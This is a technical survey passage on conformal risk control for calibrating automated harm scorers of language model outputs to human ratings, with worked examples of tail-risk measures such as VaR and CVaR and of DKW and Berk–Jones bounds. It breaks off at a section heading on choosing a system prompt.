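# Calibrating automated scorers of language model outputs to human ratings of rare harms with conformal risk control

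## Rare harms, human ratings and measures of tail risk

Conformal risk control is a family of statistical methods for setting a threshold on a model's output so that the resulting loss stays below a stated limit. It generalises conformal prediction, which attaches an error rate to any model's predictions without assumptions about how the model works. Developers of language models can use it to calibrate automated harm scores to human ratings. Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, while an automated judge can score outputs at almost no cost, but the two often disagree. The developer collects human ratings for a limited number of outputs and uses them to decide how high an automated score may be before the system blocks an output.

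### Two scores for the same answer

Suppose a chatbot answers a million prompts a day. Nearly all the answers are harmless, a few are toxic or dangerous, and the developer can pay people to read perhaps a thousand of them. An automated scorer can read the whole million. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) start from this situation and identify two defects in the automated scores. The scorer may rank answers differently from people, and its scale has no fixed meaning. In their example, an answer with a toxicity score of 0.85 could be very toxic in a conversation at work but acceptable in historical studies. A safe threshold therefore has to be set using outputs that have both a human rating and an automated score.

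The *human rating* is the harm score people give an output, here from 0 (harmless) to 1. It is usually an average over several annotators. Chen and colleagues treat it as the true loss, but allow that it is partly random because people are not perfectly consistent. When the model declines to answer, the rating is 0. The *machine score* is the harm score the automated scorer gives the same output. The *cut-off*, λ, is the machine score below which an output passes, and it is the only number the developer chooses in calibration. The *calibration set* consists of the prompts whose outputs people have rated, and the developer uses it to choose λ.

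The user supplies the remaining numbers before looking at any data. The *target level* α is the largest risk the user accepts, in the units of the human rating. The *tail level* β sets where the tail starts, so β = 0.9 means the worst tenth of prompts. The *confidence* is 1 − δ, where δ is the largest share of possible calibration sets on which the method is allowed to miss its target. With α = 0.25, β = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, a developer wants the worst tenth of prompts to have an average human rating of at most 0.25, and accepts up to a one in twenty chance of drawing a calibration set on which the method misses this target.

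A system that refuses every prompt meets any target, because refusals have rating 0. Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) give a similar medical example in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, where a program that marks every pixel of a scan as tumour misses no tumour but is useless. A good calibration method therefore keeps the risk just under α, since a risk far below α means the system withheld good answers.

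### What links the rated prompts to the later ones

Human ratings of past outputs can be used to predict future outputs only if the past and future prompts are similar in a precisely defined way. The common assumption is that prompts are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn from the same fixed population and no draw affects another. Chen and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both assume this. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, assume only *exchangeability*, a weaker condition under which the joint probability of the losses is the same in any order.

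An i.i.d. sample is always exchangeable, but the converse is false. For example, 501 prompts drawn at random, without replacement, from a log of 10,000 are exchangeable, because every order of the same 501 prompts is equally likely. They are not independent, because a prompt that has been drawn once cannot be drawn again.

Exchangeability alone determines the probability of each rank. If people rate 500 of the 501 prompts and there are no ties, the unrated one is equally likely to hold any rank from best to worst, so the chance that it is worse than all the rated ones is 1 in 501. This holds for any model, scorer or distribution of harm, which is why these methods need so few assumptions about the model. It stops holding when the order of the prompts carries information, for instance when people rated prompts from January and the model is now answering prompts from June.

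### High-probability and marginal guarantees

Calibration produces a cut-off, written λ̂ because it depends on which prompts happened to be in the calibration set. "The risk is at most α" can then mean two different things. A *high-probability guarantee* is

$$\mathbb{P}_{D}\big(R(\hat\lambda)\le\alpha\big)\ge 1-\delta,$$

where D is the calibration set and R(λ̂) is the risk over future prompts with that cut-off held fixed. A *marginal guarantee*, in its simplest form, is

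$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)\big]\le\alpha,$$

where L with index n + 1 is the loss on the next prompt after the n in the calibration set. The expectation runs over the next prompt and over the calibration set together.

If α = 0.1 and a procedure's true average loss is 0.05 on nine calibration sets out of ten and 0.5 on the tenth, the overall average is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095. The marginal guarantee therefore holds, even though one developer in ten has an average loss five times the target. The high-probability guarantee with δ = 0.05 fails, because the loss exceeds α on 10% of calibration sets. But that guarantee doesn't limit the loss on the share δ of calibration sets where it may exceed α. With ratings between 0 and 1, a procedure that meets it with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 could have an average loss of up to 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145.

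Yeh and colleagues call their bound "certain (as opposed to high-probability)", which is easy to misread. The bound has no failure probability δ, but it holds only on average over random draws of the calibration set. A high-probability bound seems more useful for a developer who calibrates once and keeps the cut-off for months, because that developer has only one calibration set and cannot average over others.

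### Ten prompts

The symbol R still needs a definition, and for rare harms the choice matters a good deal. Consider ten prompts. The model writes several candidate answers to each, the cut-off removes some of them, and the loss for a prompt is the worst human rating among the answers that pass. Sorted, the ten losses are

0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9.

Their mean is 0.17. Ten mildly rude answers scored 0.17 each would have the same mean, so the mean cannot distinguish a model that is always mildly rude from one that is nearly always fine but occasionally terrible.

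A *quantile* locates a position in the sorted losses. If F(x) is the share of cases with a loss of at most x, the p-quantile is the smallest loss that at least a share p of cases do not exceed:

$$F^{-1}(p)=\inf\{x: F(x)\ge p\}.$$

*Value at risk* (VaR) at level β is the β-quantile. Eight of the ten losses are at most 0.2, so VaR at 0.8 is 0.2. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level β is the average of all the quantiles from β up to 1:

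$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta=\frac{1}{1-\beta}\int_\beta^1 F^{-1}(p)\,dp.$$

At β = 0.8, this is the average of the two worst losses, (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.7. Now suppose the worst loss rises from 0.9 to 1.0.

| Measure | Worst loss 0.9 | Worst loss 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| VaR at 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| CVaR at 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 |

VaR does not change because it depends on how many losses are above 0.2, which is two in either case, and not on how far above it they are. The last two losses could both be 0.21 or both be 1.0, and VaR would still be 0.2. Chen and colleagues object to methods that control a single quantile for this reason.

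CVaR helps only if β suits the rarity of the harm. If one prompt in a thousand has a loss of 0.9 and all others have a loss of 0, the mean is 0.0009 and VaR at β = 0.99 is 0. CVaR at β = 0.99 is 0.09, because it averages the worst hundredth of prompts, which contains nine harmless cases for each harmful one. CVaR reaches 0.9 only when β is at least 0.999. A user who picks β = 0.9 out of habit gets a CVaR of 0.009 and may overlook a catastrophic harm.

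The common description of CVaR as "the average loss beyond the VaR" can also mislead. In the ten-prompt example, the average of the losses at or above 0.2 is (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3, or 0.53, but CVaR is 0.7. Oliveira (2026), in *Tail Risk Optimization with Discrete Distributions*, warns that the two averages need not agree for discrete losses. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (expected shortfall is another name for CVaR), compared competing definitions and found that most of them coincide for continuous losses but may differ when the distribution has jumps. Human ratings have many jumps, and six of the ten losses above are exactly 0. The integral formula handles jumps by counting only part of an observation when necessary. At β = 0.85 the tail holds one and a half prompts, so CVaR is (0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5)/1.5, or about 0.77.

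### Distortion risk measures

The mean, VaR and CVaR are all weighted averages of quantiles. A *distortion risk measure* is any quantity of the form

$$R_\psi(F)=\int_0^1 F^{-1}(p)\,d\psi(p),$$

where the weight measure ψ spreads a total weight of 1 over the levels between 0 and 1. Spreading it evenly over the whole range gives the mean. Putting all of it on the single point β gives VaR, and spreading it evenly from β to 1 gives CVaR. Shi and colleagues also use an average of the quantiles between two chosen levels, which leaves out the very worst cases on purpose. On a sample, the integral becomes a weighted sum of the sorted losses, and statisticians call such a sum an *L-statistic*. In the ten-prompt example CVaR at 0.8 is the L-statistic with weight one half on each of the last two losses and zero on the rest.

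*Systemic Risk* (2019) lists the properties that characterise these measures, several of which are easy to interpret for harm ratings. Adding 0.1 to every rating adds 0.1 to the risk. Moving the ratings from a 0–1 scale to a 0–100 scale multiplies the risk by 100, so the user only has to rescale α. If no prompt's loss goes down, the risk cannot go down. This last property, monotonicity, makes it possible to control the risk with a single cut-off, λ. Raising λ lets more answers through, so the worst rating among them, and therefore the risk, either stays the same or rises.

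### Origins in insurance and finance

An insurer has to charge more than the expected claim, and the question is how much more. Wang (1996), in *Premium Calculation by Transforming the Layer Premium Density*, studied premiums that come from distorting the probabilities of large claims and then taking the mean. Let S(t) be the probability that the loss exceeds t. The premium is

$$\pi(X)=\int_0^\infty g(S(t))\,dt,$$

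where g never decreases, with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. If g(u) = u this is the ordinary mean. If g lies above u, small probabilities count for more than their size. The candidate that Wang found most plausible for actuaries was the proportional hazard transform, which takes g(u) = u^γ with γ between 0 and 1. For the ten prompts and γ = 1/2 it gives about 0.38, more than twice the mean. CVaR at 0.8 belongs to the same family, with g(u) equal to 5u until it reaches 1 and flat from there on, and the integral again comes to 0.7.

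The idea has a counterpart in economics, Yaari's dual theory of choice (1987), which Wang's 1994 working paper refers to. Standard expected-utility theory represents a person's caution by a curved value for money and leaves the probabilities unchanged, whereas Yaari's theory keeps value linear in money and adjusts the probabilities. *On Optimal Reinsurance Policy with Distortion Risk Measures and Premiums* (2014) uses a change of variable to turn the premium formula into a weighted integral of VaR, with weight function 1 − g(1 − p), which is the form used in work on language models.

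In finance, the starting point was VaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, describe it as very popular, with β usually at 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99, but note that it is hard to minimise when computed from scenarios because it can have many local minima. They also note that it lacks *subadditivity*, the property that the risk of a sum is never more than the sum of the risks.

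A small example with harm ratings shows that VaR is not subadditive. Suppose people rate ten prompts separately for toxicity and for leaks of private data. One prompt scores 0.9 for toxicity, a different one scores 0.9 for leaks, and all other ratings are 0. At β = 0.85 the VaR of each harm is 0, since nine prompts in ten score 0. When the two ratings for each prompt are added, two prompts in ten score 0.9, so the VaR of the total is 0.9, even though separate audits of the two harms would each report a VaR of 0. CVaR at the same level is 0.6 for each harm and 0.9 for the total, which is below the sum of 1.2.

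### CVaR as a minimum over a threshold

Rockafellar and Uryasev's main contribution was a formula that yields CVaR without finding VaR first. Rockafellar and Uryasev published it in the *Journal of Risk* in 2000:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(X)=\min_{t}\Big\{\,t+\frac{1}{1-\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(X-t,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

For the ten prompts at β = 0.8, the expression in braces is t plus half the sum of the excesses over t. It falls from 0.85 at t = 0 to 0.75 at t = 0.1, stays at 0.7 from t = 0.2 to t = 0.5, and rises to 0.75 at t = 0.6. The minimum, 0.7, is the CVaR, and the smallest t that attains it, 0.2, is the VaR.

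Raising t by a small amount ε increases the first term by ε and reduces the second by ε times the share of cases above t, divided by 1 − β. As t rises, the expression therefore decreases while more than 1 − β of the cases lie above t, and increases once fewer than 1 − β do. Its minimum is at the β-quantile, where it equals VaR plus the average excess over VaR within the tail, which is the tail average.

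The 1999 proof assumes a loss distribution without jumps. A later article, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, covers discrete losses, and Yeh and colleagues state the formula for any real-valued loss. (The letters change from paper to paper: Rockafellar and Uryasev write α for the threshold t, and Yeh and colleagues write δ for the tail level.)

For any fixed t, the expression in braces is at least as large as the CVaR, and it is an ordinary average of a transformed loss. A method that can only control averages can therefore control CVaR through the transformed loss, though the bound is loose if t is badly chosen. A marginal guarantee on CVaR takes the tail over calibration sets and prompts together. This pooled CVaR is minimized over a single t shared by all calibration sets, so it is at least as large as the average of the CVaRs computed separately for each set.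 Keeping the pooled CVaR below α therefore also keeps that average below α.

### Mixtures of CVaRs

There are infinitely many distortion risk measures, but researchers keep returning to CVaR. The main reason is that every *spectral risk measure*, meaning a distortion risk measure whose weights never decrease towards the worst cases, is a mixture of CVaRs at different levels.

Pichler (2012), in *Spectral Risk Measures, With Adaptions For Stochastic Optimization*, has a short proof by integration by parts, and the idea is geometric. Draw the weight as a curve σ(p) over the levels from 0 to 1. If it never falls, one can build it from horizontal slabs, each of which starts at some level u and runs all the way to 1. A slab of height h that starts at u has area h(1 − u), and the average of the quantiles over that slab is CVaR at level u. So

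$$\int_0^1 F^{-1}(p)\,\sigma(p)\,dp=\int_0^1 \mathrm{CVaR}_u\,d\mu(u),$$

where μ puts weight σ(0) on level 0 and weight (1 − u)dσ(u) on each later level at which the curve rises. The areas add up to 1 because the total weight is 1.

Suppose a weight curve has height 0.5 up to level 0.8 and height 3 from there on. The bottom slab starts at level 0 and has area 0.5, so it contributes half the mean. The upper slab has height 2.5 and width 0.2, so its area is also 0.5 and it contributes half of CVaR at 0.8. For the ten prompts, the measure is 0.5 × 0.17 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.435. Weighting the sorted losses directly, with 0.05 on each of the first eight and 0.3 on each of the last two, gives the same number. VaR can't be decomposed this way because its weight is concentrated at β and drops to zero beyond it, where the worst cases are.

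This condition on the weights is equivalent to subadditivity. *Dynamic Reinsurance in Discrete Time Minimizing the Insurer's Cost of Capital* (2020) includes the lemma that a distortion risk measure is subadditive if and only if g is concave, and g is concave exactly when the weights never decrease towards the worst cases. A user who wants a subadditive distortion risk measure therefore has to use a mixture of CVaRs. More generally, van Beesten (2024) explains in *Quantifying the degree of risk aversion of spectral risk measures* that any coherent risk measure that depends only on the loss distribution is a worst case over a set of such mixtures. A coherent risk measure is monotone and subadditive, and it shifts and rescales with the losses.

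One CVaR bound therefore covers many other measures. CVaR at level u never decreases as u rises, so a cut-off that keeps CVaR at 0.9 below α also keeps the mean below α, along with VaR at 0.9 and every mixture of CVaRs whose levels are all 0.9 or lower. CVaR also has a single parameter that is easy to interpret, and Chen and colleagues call it the most interpretable and widely used of the distortion measures. Van Beesten gives CVaR at level u a "degree of risk aversion" of u and places every other spectral measure on the same scale, using a parameter p to set how strongly the more cautious components count. The half-and-half mixture above has degree 0.4 (the average of its levels, 0 and 0.8) when p = 1 and about 0.67 when p = −1.

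The coverage extends only to β, the level the user chose. A measure that keeps adding weight beyond β, as the proportional hazard transform does up to the worst case, can exceed α even when CVaR at β does not. To bound such a measure, one must control CVaR at levels closer to 1, where each calibration set contains fewer and fewer rated prompts.

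## 2021 to 2023: From guarantees on average loss to bounds on the tail

The first guarantees of this kind controlled the average loss. Three papers published between January 2021 and August 2022, by overlapping groups of authors, give three ways to do this. Later methods for tails reuse their arguments. Most of the papers' examples come from image recognition, where λ sets how many labels or pixels a program includes in its answer, so a larger λ is safer. Here, a higher cut-off on the machine score is riskier because more answers pass, so the formulas below reverse the direction of the published ones.

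### Raising the cut-off until the bound reaches the target

Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, consider a program that returns a set of answers instead of a single one. In their example, it reads an MRI scan and lists the diagnoses a doctor should still test for. Missing a stroke incurs a loss of 100, and missing a normal result incurs a loss of 0.1. Adding a diagnosis to the list can never increase the loss, so the developer looks for the shortest lists that keep the average loss below α. Similarly, making the cut-off for chatbot answers stricter can never make the worst human rating among those that pass any worse.

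The method needs an *upper confidence bound* at each cut-off, a number R̂⁺(λ) computed from the calibration set that is at least the true risk R(λ) with probability at least 1 − δ. The developer starts at the strictest cut-off and raises it for as long as the bound stays below α:

$$\hat\lambda=\sup\{\lambda:\ \hat R^{+}(\lambda')<\alpha\ \text{ for all }\lambda'\le\lambda\}.$$

A developer who checks a hundred cut-offs relies on a hundred bounds, each of which may fail with probability δ, but the probability of ending up with a cut-off whose true risk is above α is still at most δ. To see why, let λ* be the highest cut-off whose true risk is at most α. If the risk changes continuously, it equals α at λ*. Nobody knows λ*, but it is a fixed number that depends on the population of prompts and not on which of them people rated. Suppose the developer ends up with a cut-off whose risk is above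 α. Since the risk never falls as the cut-off rises, this cut-off lies above λ*, so the developer passed λ* on the way up and found a bound below α there. The true risk at λ* is α, so that bound was too low, which happens with probability at most δ. A failure at any other cut-off can't lead the developer to a risk above α unless the bound at λ* fails too.

Bates and colleagues note that this argument works for any monotone risk, not only an average, if there is a valid bound at each cut-off. Later authors could therefore keep the rule and replace only the bound.

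For losses between 0 and 1, the simplest bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

$$\hat R^{+}(\lambda)=\hat R(\lambda)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where R̂(λ) is the average loss on the n prompts in the calibration set. At δ = 0.05 the added margin is 0.087 for 200 rated prompts and 0.039 for 1,000. A developer with a target of α = 0.1 therefore needs a calibration average below about 0.013 with 200 ratings, or below 0.061 with 1,000.

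Bates and colleagues include this bound only as an illustration. It ignores the variance of the losses, which is small when nearly all harm ratings are 0. An empirical Bernstein bound uses the observed standard deviation. For 1,000 prompts whose losses have a standard deviation of 0.1, it adds 0.017 instead of 0.039. For bounded losses in general, Bates and colleagues recommend an even tighter bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. They recommend the exact binomial bound when every loss is 0 or 1.

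### Testing each cut-off

Some risks do not always rise as the cut-off loosens. One example is the share of displayed answers that are harmful. If the system displays only one answer at a strict cut-off, and that answer is harmful, the share is 100%. If a looser cut-off adds nine harmless answers, the share drops to 10%. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) handles risks like this one by treating calibration as multiple hypothesis testing.

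The developer fixes a finite list of N cut-offs. For each one, the null hypothesis is that the cut-off is unsafe, R(λ) > α. The developer uses the calibration set to compute a p-value for each cut-off, which is small when the observed average loss would be surprisingly low for an unsafe cut-off. Rejecting the null hypothesis means declaring the cut-off safe. The developer must keep the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of declaring at least one unsafe cut-off safe, below δ.

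The Bonferroni correction achieves this by accepting a cut-off only if its p-value is at most δ/N. With 100 cut-offs and δ = 0.05, that limit is 0.0005. Using Hoeffding's inequality with 1,000 rated prompts and α = 0.1, the average loss on the calibration data then has to be below 0.038, compared with 0.061 for a single test.

*Fixed sequence testing* avoids this loss. The developer orders the cut-offs before looking at the ratings, normally from strictest to loosest, tests each at the full level δ, and stops at the first one that fails. The developer can declare an unsafe cut-off safe only if the first unsafe one in the order wrongly passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. This is the earlier proof with λ* replaced by the first unsafe cut-off, and it no longer requires the risk to be monotone. However, if a safe region lies beyond an unsafe one, the developer will usually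 stop before reaching it. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore also describe a version that divides δ among several starting points.

When the risk is monotone, fixed sequence testing and the rule of Bates and colleagues pick the same cut-off from the same list if they use the same inequality, because the p-value is below δ exactly when the upper confidence bound is below α. A further advantage of Learn Then Test is that its guarantee covers every cut-off that passes, so the developer can choose the most useful one on the same data without weakening the guarantee. The method also extends to several risks with separate targets, such as toxicity and leaks of private data.

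### Adding one worst-case prompt

With Hoeffding's inequality, the margin shrinks only with the square root of n. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, drop the confidence level and ask only for a marginal guarantee. In exchange the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The developer adds one imaginary prompt to the calibration set, gives it the largest possible loss B, and takes the highest cut-off at which the average is still within the target:

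$$\hat\lambda=\sup\Big\{\lambda:\ \frac{L_1(\lambda)+\dots+L_n(\lambda)+B}{n+1}\le\alpha\Big\}.$$

With 200 rated prompts, B = 1 and α = 0.1, the losses on those prompts may average up to (0.1 × 201 − 1)/200 = 0.0955. The limit from Hoeffding's inequality was only 0.013.

The derivation assumes exchangeable prompts, losses that never fall as the cut-off rises, and a technical continuity condition. If people had also rated the next prompt, one could pick the highest cut-off λ′ at which the true average loss over all n + 1 prompts is at most α. That prompt's loss is unknown, so the actual rule replaces it with B, which is at least as large. The rule is therefore at least as strict, and λ̂ ≤ λ′. Because losses never fall as the cut-off rises, the next prompt's loss at λ̂ is at most its loss at λ′.

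It remains to bound the loss at λ′. This cut-off depends on the n + 1 prompts as a group and not on their order, and exchangeability makes the next prompt equally likely to be any member of the group. Its expected loss at λ′ is therefore the group's average loss at λ′, which is at most α by construction. So

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)]\le\mathbb{E}[L_{n+1}(\lambda')]\le\alpha.$$

When the loss is either 0 or 1, the procedure is ordinary conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and colleagues also show that the expected loss stays close to α. If the losses are i.i.d. and non-negative, and have zero probability of jumping at any cut-off fixed in advance, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1), which is 0.090 in the example.

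The developer needs a minimum number of rated prompts because the average includes the imaginary prompt. Even if every real loss is 0, the average is B/(n + 1), so with B = 1, a target of 0.1 requires at least 9 rated prompts and a target of 0.001 requires at least 999. With fewer, the developer has to use the strictest setting, at which the chatbot refuses everything.

In the first experiments, the average loss was close to the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a program that marks polyps in images of the gut, using 1,000 images and a target of 0.1 for the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 0.0987, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. With 4,000 photographs of everyday objects, the average loss was 0.0996 and the standard deviation 0.0052. The spread matters to a developer who calibrates only once. If the polyp results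 roughly follow a bell curve, the measured loss was above 0.1 in about 45% of the splits, although some of the spread comes from measuring the loss on only 781 test images. The theorem allows this because its expectation is over the calibration data as well as the test point, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out.

Without monotonicity, the guarantee can fail completely. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a loss for which the expected loss under the rule comes arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. They restore the guarantee by replacing each prompt's loss at λ with its largest loss at λ or any stricter cut-off, but this makes the chosen cut-off stricter than necessary unless the loss was already nearly monotone. Applying the same correction to the average curve instead of each prompt's curve gives a less strict cut-off, but *Conformal Risk Control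 under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that the guarantee then holds only asymptotically, as the calibration set grows. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) includes a different kind of result, a bound on how far a fitted parameter moves when one observation is left out. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by using the worst rating among the answers that pass, which is always monotone.

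### When the average meets its target and the tail does not

Suppose the target for the mean loss is 0.05, and at some cut-off 50 of 1,000 prompts have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0. The mean loss is 0.05, so this cut-off meets the target, but CVaR is 0.5 at level 0.9 and 1 at level 0.95.

For losses between 0 and 1, CVaR at level β is never more than the mean divided by 1 − β. A developer who wants CVaR at 0.9 to be at most 0.25 can therefore use any of the three methods with a target of 0.025 for the mean. With conformal risk control, the result is again only a marginal guarantee. The bound is exact if fewer than one prompt in ten has any loss, because the mean then comes entirely from the tail. It is loose if mild harm is common. When every prompt has a loss of 0.1, for example, CVaR is 0.1 but the bound is 1.

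Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, measured how much guarantees change when the target is CVaR instead of the mean. They set the threshold at which an image classifier reports an object, using 500 calibration images from MS-COCO and a loss that combines missed and falsely reported objects. The threshold with the best guarantee on the mean had a guaranteed mean of 0.088 and a guaranteed CVaR at 0.9 of 0.472. Choosing the threshold for CVaR lowered the CVaR guarantee only slightly, to 0.453. The difference was larger for a program that labels emotions in Reddit comments. Selecting for the mean gave guarantees of 0.147 on the mean and 0.700 on CVaR, while selecting for CVaR gave 0.241 on the mean and 0.570 on CVaR.

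Conformal risk control offered no direct way to set such a target. According to Yeh and colleagues, "Conformal Risk Control" had raised how to control CVaR as an open question.

### Bounding the whole distribution

Snell and colleagues bound all the quantiles of the loss together. As before, let F(x) be the share of prompts with a loss of at most x, and suppose another distribution function G lies on or below F everywhere. Then G assigns at least as much weight to large losses, and each of its quantiles is at least as large as the corresponding quantile of F. A distortion risk measure averages quantiles with non-negative weights, so

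$$G(x)\le F(x)\ \text{for all }x\quad\Longrightarrow\quad R_\psi(F)\le R_\psi(G).$$

If the developer can compute a G that lies below F with probability at least 1 − δ, then with that same probability the mean, VaR and CVaR of G are all upper bounds on those of F simultaneously. The developer can therefore choose the risk measure after seeing the data. Snell and colleagues have in mind an external auditor who changes the reporting requirements after calibration.

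To build G, the developer sorts the calibration losses, X₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ X₍ₙ₎, and finds numbers b₁ ≤ … ≤ bₙ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, F(X₍ᵢ₎) ≥ bᵢ for every i at once. Because F might not rise between one sorted loss and the next, G stays at bᵢ from X₍ᵢ₎ until the next loss. After the largest observed loss, G stays at bₙ until the maximum possible loss, where it jumps to 1.

The size of this last jump, 1 − bₙ, matters especially for rare harms because it is the share of future prompts that the bound treats as having the worst possible rating, even if no rated prompt came close to it.

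When a developer compares m cut-offs, Snell and colleagues replace δ with δ/m. Bates and colleagues' argument shows that this correction is unnecessary when the risk is monotone and the developer uses a rule that raises the cut-off step by step.

### The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz band

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits the distance between F and the observed distribution function F̂ₙ, which is the share of *calibration* prompts with a loss of at most x:

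$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\sup_x|\hat F_n(x)-F(x)|\ge\varepsilon\Big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the half-width of a band that contains F with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The lower edge of the band, F̂ₙ − ε, serves as G. Its quantile at level p is the observed quantile at level p + ε, so the developer reads each quantile a little further up the sorted list. Above level 1 − ε the list has run out, and the bound uses the maximum loss. If ε is smaller than 1 − β and the maximum loss is 1, the bound on CVaR is

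$$\frac{1}{1-\beta}\Big(\int_{\beta+\varepsilon}^{1}\hat F_n^{-1}(q)\,dq+\varepsilon\Big).$$

Compared with the observed CVaR, this drops the mildest slice of the tail, of width ε, and adds a slice of the same width with a loss of 1.

At δ = 0.05 and n = 200, the half-width ε is 0.096. The tail beyond β = 0.9 is only 0.1 wide, so the bound replaces 96% of it with the maximum loss. Even if all 200 prompts had a human rating of 0, the developer could guarantee only that CVaR at 0.9 is at most 0.96. With 6,000 rated prompts, ε falls to 0.0175, and the bound replaces about a sixth of the tail. If all the ratings were 0, the guarantee would then be 0.175, so the developer could meet a target of 0.25 but not 0.15. At β = 0.99 the tail is 0.01 wide, and even with 6,000 prompts the bound replaces all of it, so the developer can guarantee nothing below the maximum loss. Getting ε below 0.01 takes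 about 18,400 prompts.

These figures use the two-sided band, as Chen and colleagues do. Only the lower edge matters here, and Snell and colleagues use a one-sided band, which replaces log(2/δ) with log(1/δ). This reduces ε to 0.087 for 200 prompts and 0.0158 for 6,000, both still too wide for β = 0.99.

Part of this comes from requiring the band to have constant width. For 200 prompts, the two-sided band bounds VaR at 0.9 by the largest rating, and the one-sided band bounds it by the 198th smallest. A developer who cares only about that quantile can instead use the binomial distribution, which gives the 188th smallest rating as the bound.

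### The Berk–Jones bound

The band has the same width everywhere, although the uncertainty is smaller at the extremes than in the middle. If the losses have a continuous distribution F, then F(X) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so F(X₍ᵢ₎) behaves like the i-th smallest of n uniform random numbers, which has a Beta(i, n − i + 1) distribution. The bounds remain valid when ratings are tied. With n = 200, the standard deviation of F(X₍ᵢ₎) is 0.035 in the middle of the sample and 0.005 at the largest observation. A half-width of 0.096 is therefore less than three standard deviations in the middle but about nineteen at the largest observation.

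In 1979, Berk and Jones proposed a statistic that corrects for this by measuring every deviation as a probability. Snell and colleagues' construction has four steps.

1. For each i, let I_u(i, n − i + 1) be the probability that the i-th smallest of n uniform random numbers is at most u.
2. Evaluate this at u = F(X₍ᵢ₎) and take the minimum over i. Although F is unknown, the distribution of the minimum depends only on n.
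3. Use software to find the critical value s, the largest number that the minimum reaches or exceeds with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. For each i, solve I_b(i, n − i + 1) = s for b. The solution is bᵢ.

The distance between bᵢ and i/n is then large where the Beta distribution is wide and small where it is narrow, so the bound is tighter than DKW in the tail. For the largest observation, bₙ = s^(1/n), because all n uniform numbers are at most u with probability uⁿ. The critical value s is at most δ, because a single comparison fails with probability s, and at least δ/n, because n comparisons at level δ/n fail with a combined probability of at most δ. These limits give a range for the part of the tail that the Berk–Jones bound replaces with the maximum loss.

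| Share of the tail replaced, δ = 0.05 | Two-sided DKW | Berk–Jones |
|---|---|---|
| 200 prompts, β = 0.9 | 96% | 15–41% |
| 200 prompts, β = 0.99 | 100% | 100% |
| 6,000 prompts, β = 0.9 | 17.5% | 0.5–1.9% |
| 6,000 prompts, β = 0.99 | 100% | 5–19% |

With 6,000 ratings, then, Berk–Jones gives a usable bound on the worst hundredth of prompts and DKW gives none. With 200 ratings, neither does.

Snell and colleagues tighten the bound further for tail measures. CVaR at 0.9 does not depend on the lower quantiles, so their *truncated* Berk–Jones statistic takes the minimum only over the sorted losses that affect levels above β. Making fewer comparisons raises the critical value, which tightens the remaining bounds.

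Their main comparison uses 500 MS-COCO images for calibration, 1,500 for testing, and a grid of 500 candidate thresholds. The constant-width band in the table is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov version, which is nearly as wide as one-sided DKW. The last column shows the loss on the test images.

| Measure | Constant-width band | Berk–Jones | Truncated Berk–Jones | Bound for that measure only | Actual loss |
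|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.142 | 0.088 | – | 0.055 | 0.048 |
| VaR at 0.9 | 0.287 | 0.179 | – | 0.166 | 0.13–0.15 |
| CVaR at 0.9 | 0.971 | 0.453 | 0.419 | – | 0.21–0.23 |

The guarantee is 0.971 because dividing δ = 0.05 by 500 thresholds leaves 0.0001 for each, which makes the one-sided half-width 0.096 for 500 images. As in the example with 200 prompts, the band replaces 96% of the tail with the maximum loss of 1. Converting a bound on the mean into a bound on a quantile works no better. The one method in the comparison that controls only the mean with a Hoeffding-type inequality gave a guarantee of 0.968 for VaR.

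The table also shows that bounds covering every measure at once are looser. For the mean, the specialised bound of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas is only 0.007 above the actual loss, while Berk–Jones is 0.040 above it. For CVaR, even the truncated bound is twice the actual loss. None of the CVaR guarantees failed in 1,000 trials, although δ = 0.05 would have allowed about 50 failures. This is partly due to the division by 500, since neighbouring thresholds give nearly the same losses and their bounds tend to fail together. But guarantees for a single fixed threshold on other datasets also failed in at most 0.5% of trials, so the division isn't the whole explanation. Shi and colleagues found the same in 2026 with 200 calibration points and 90% confidence, where the truncated bound kept CVaR below the target in every trial. Chen and colleagues also regard the DKW and Berk–Jones bounds as conservative,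 and they propose a tighter one based on L-statistics.

### Choosing a system prompt

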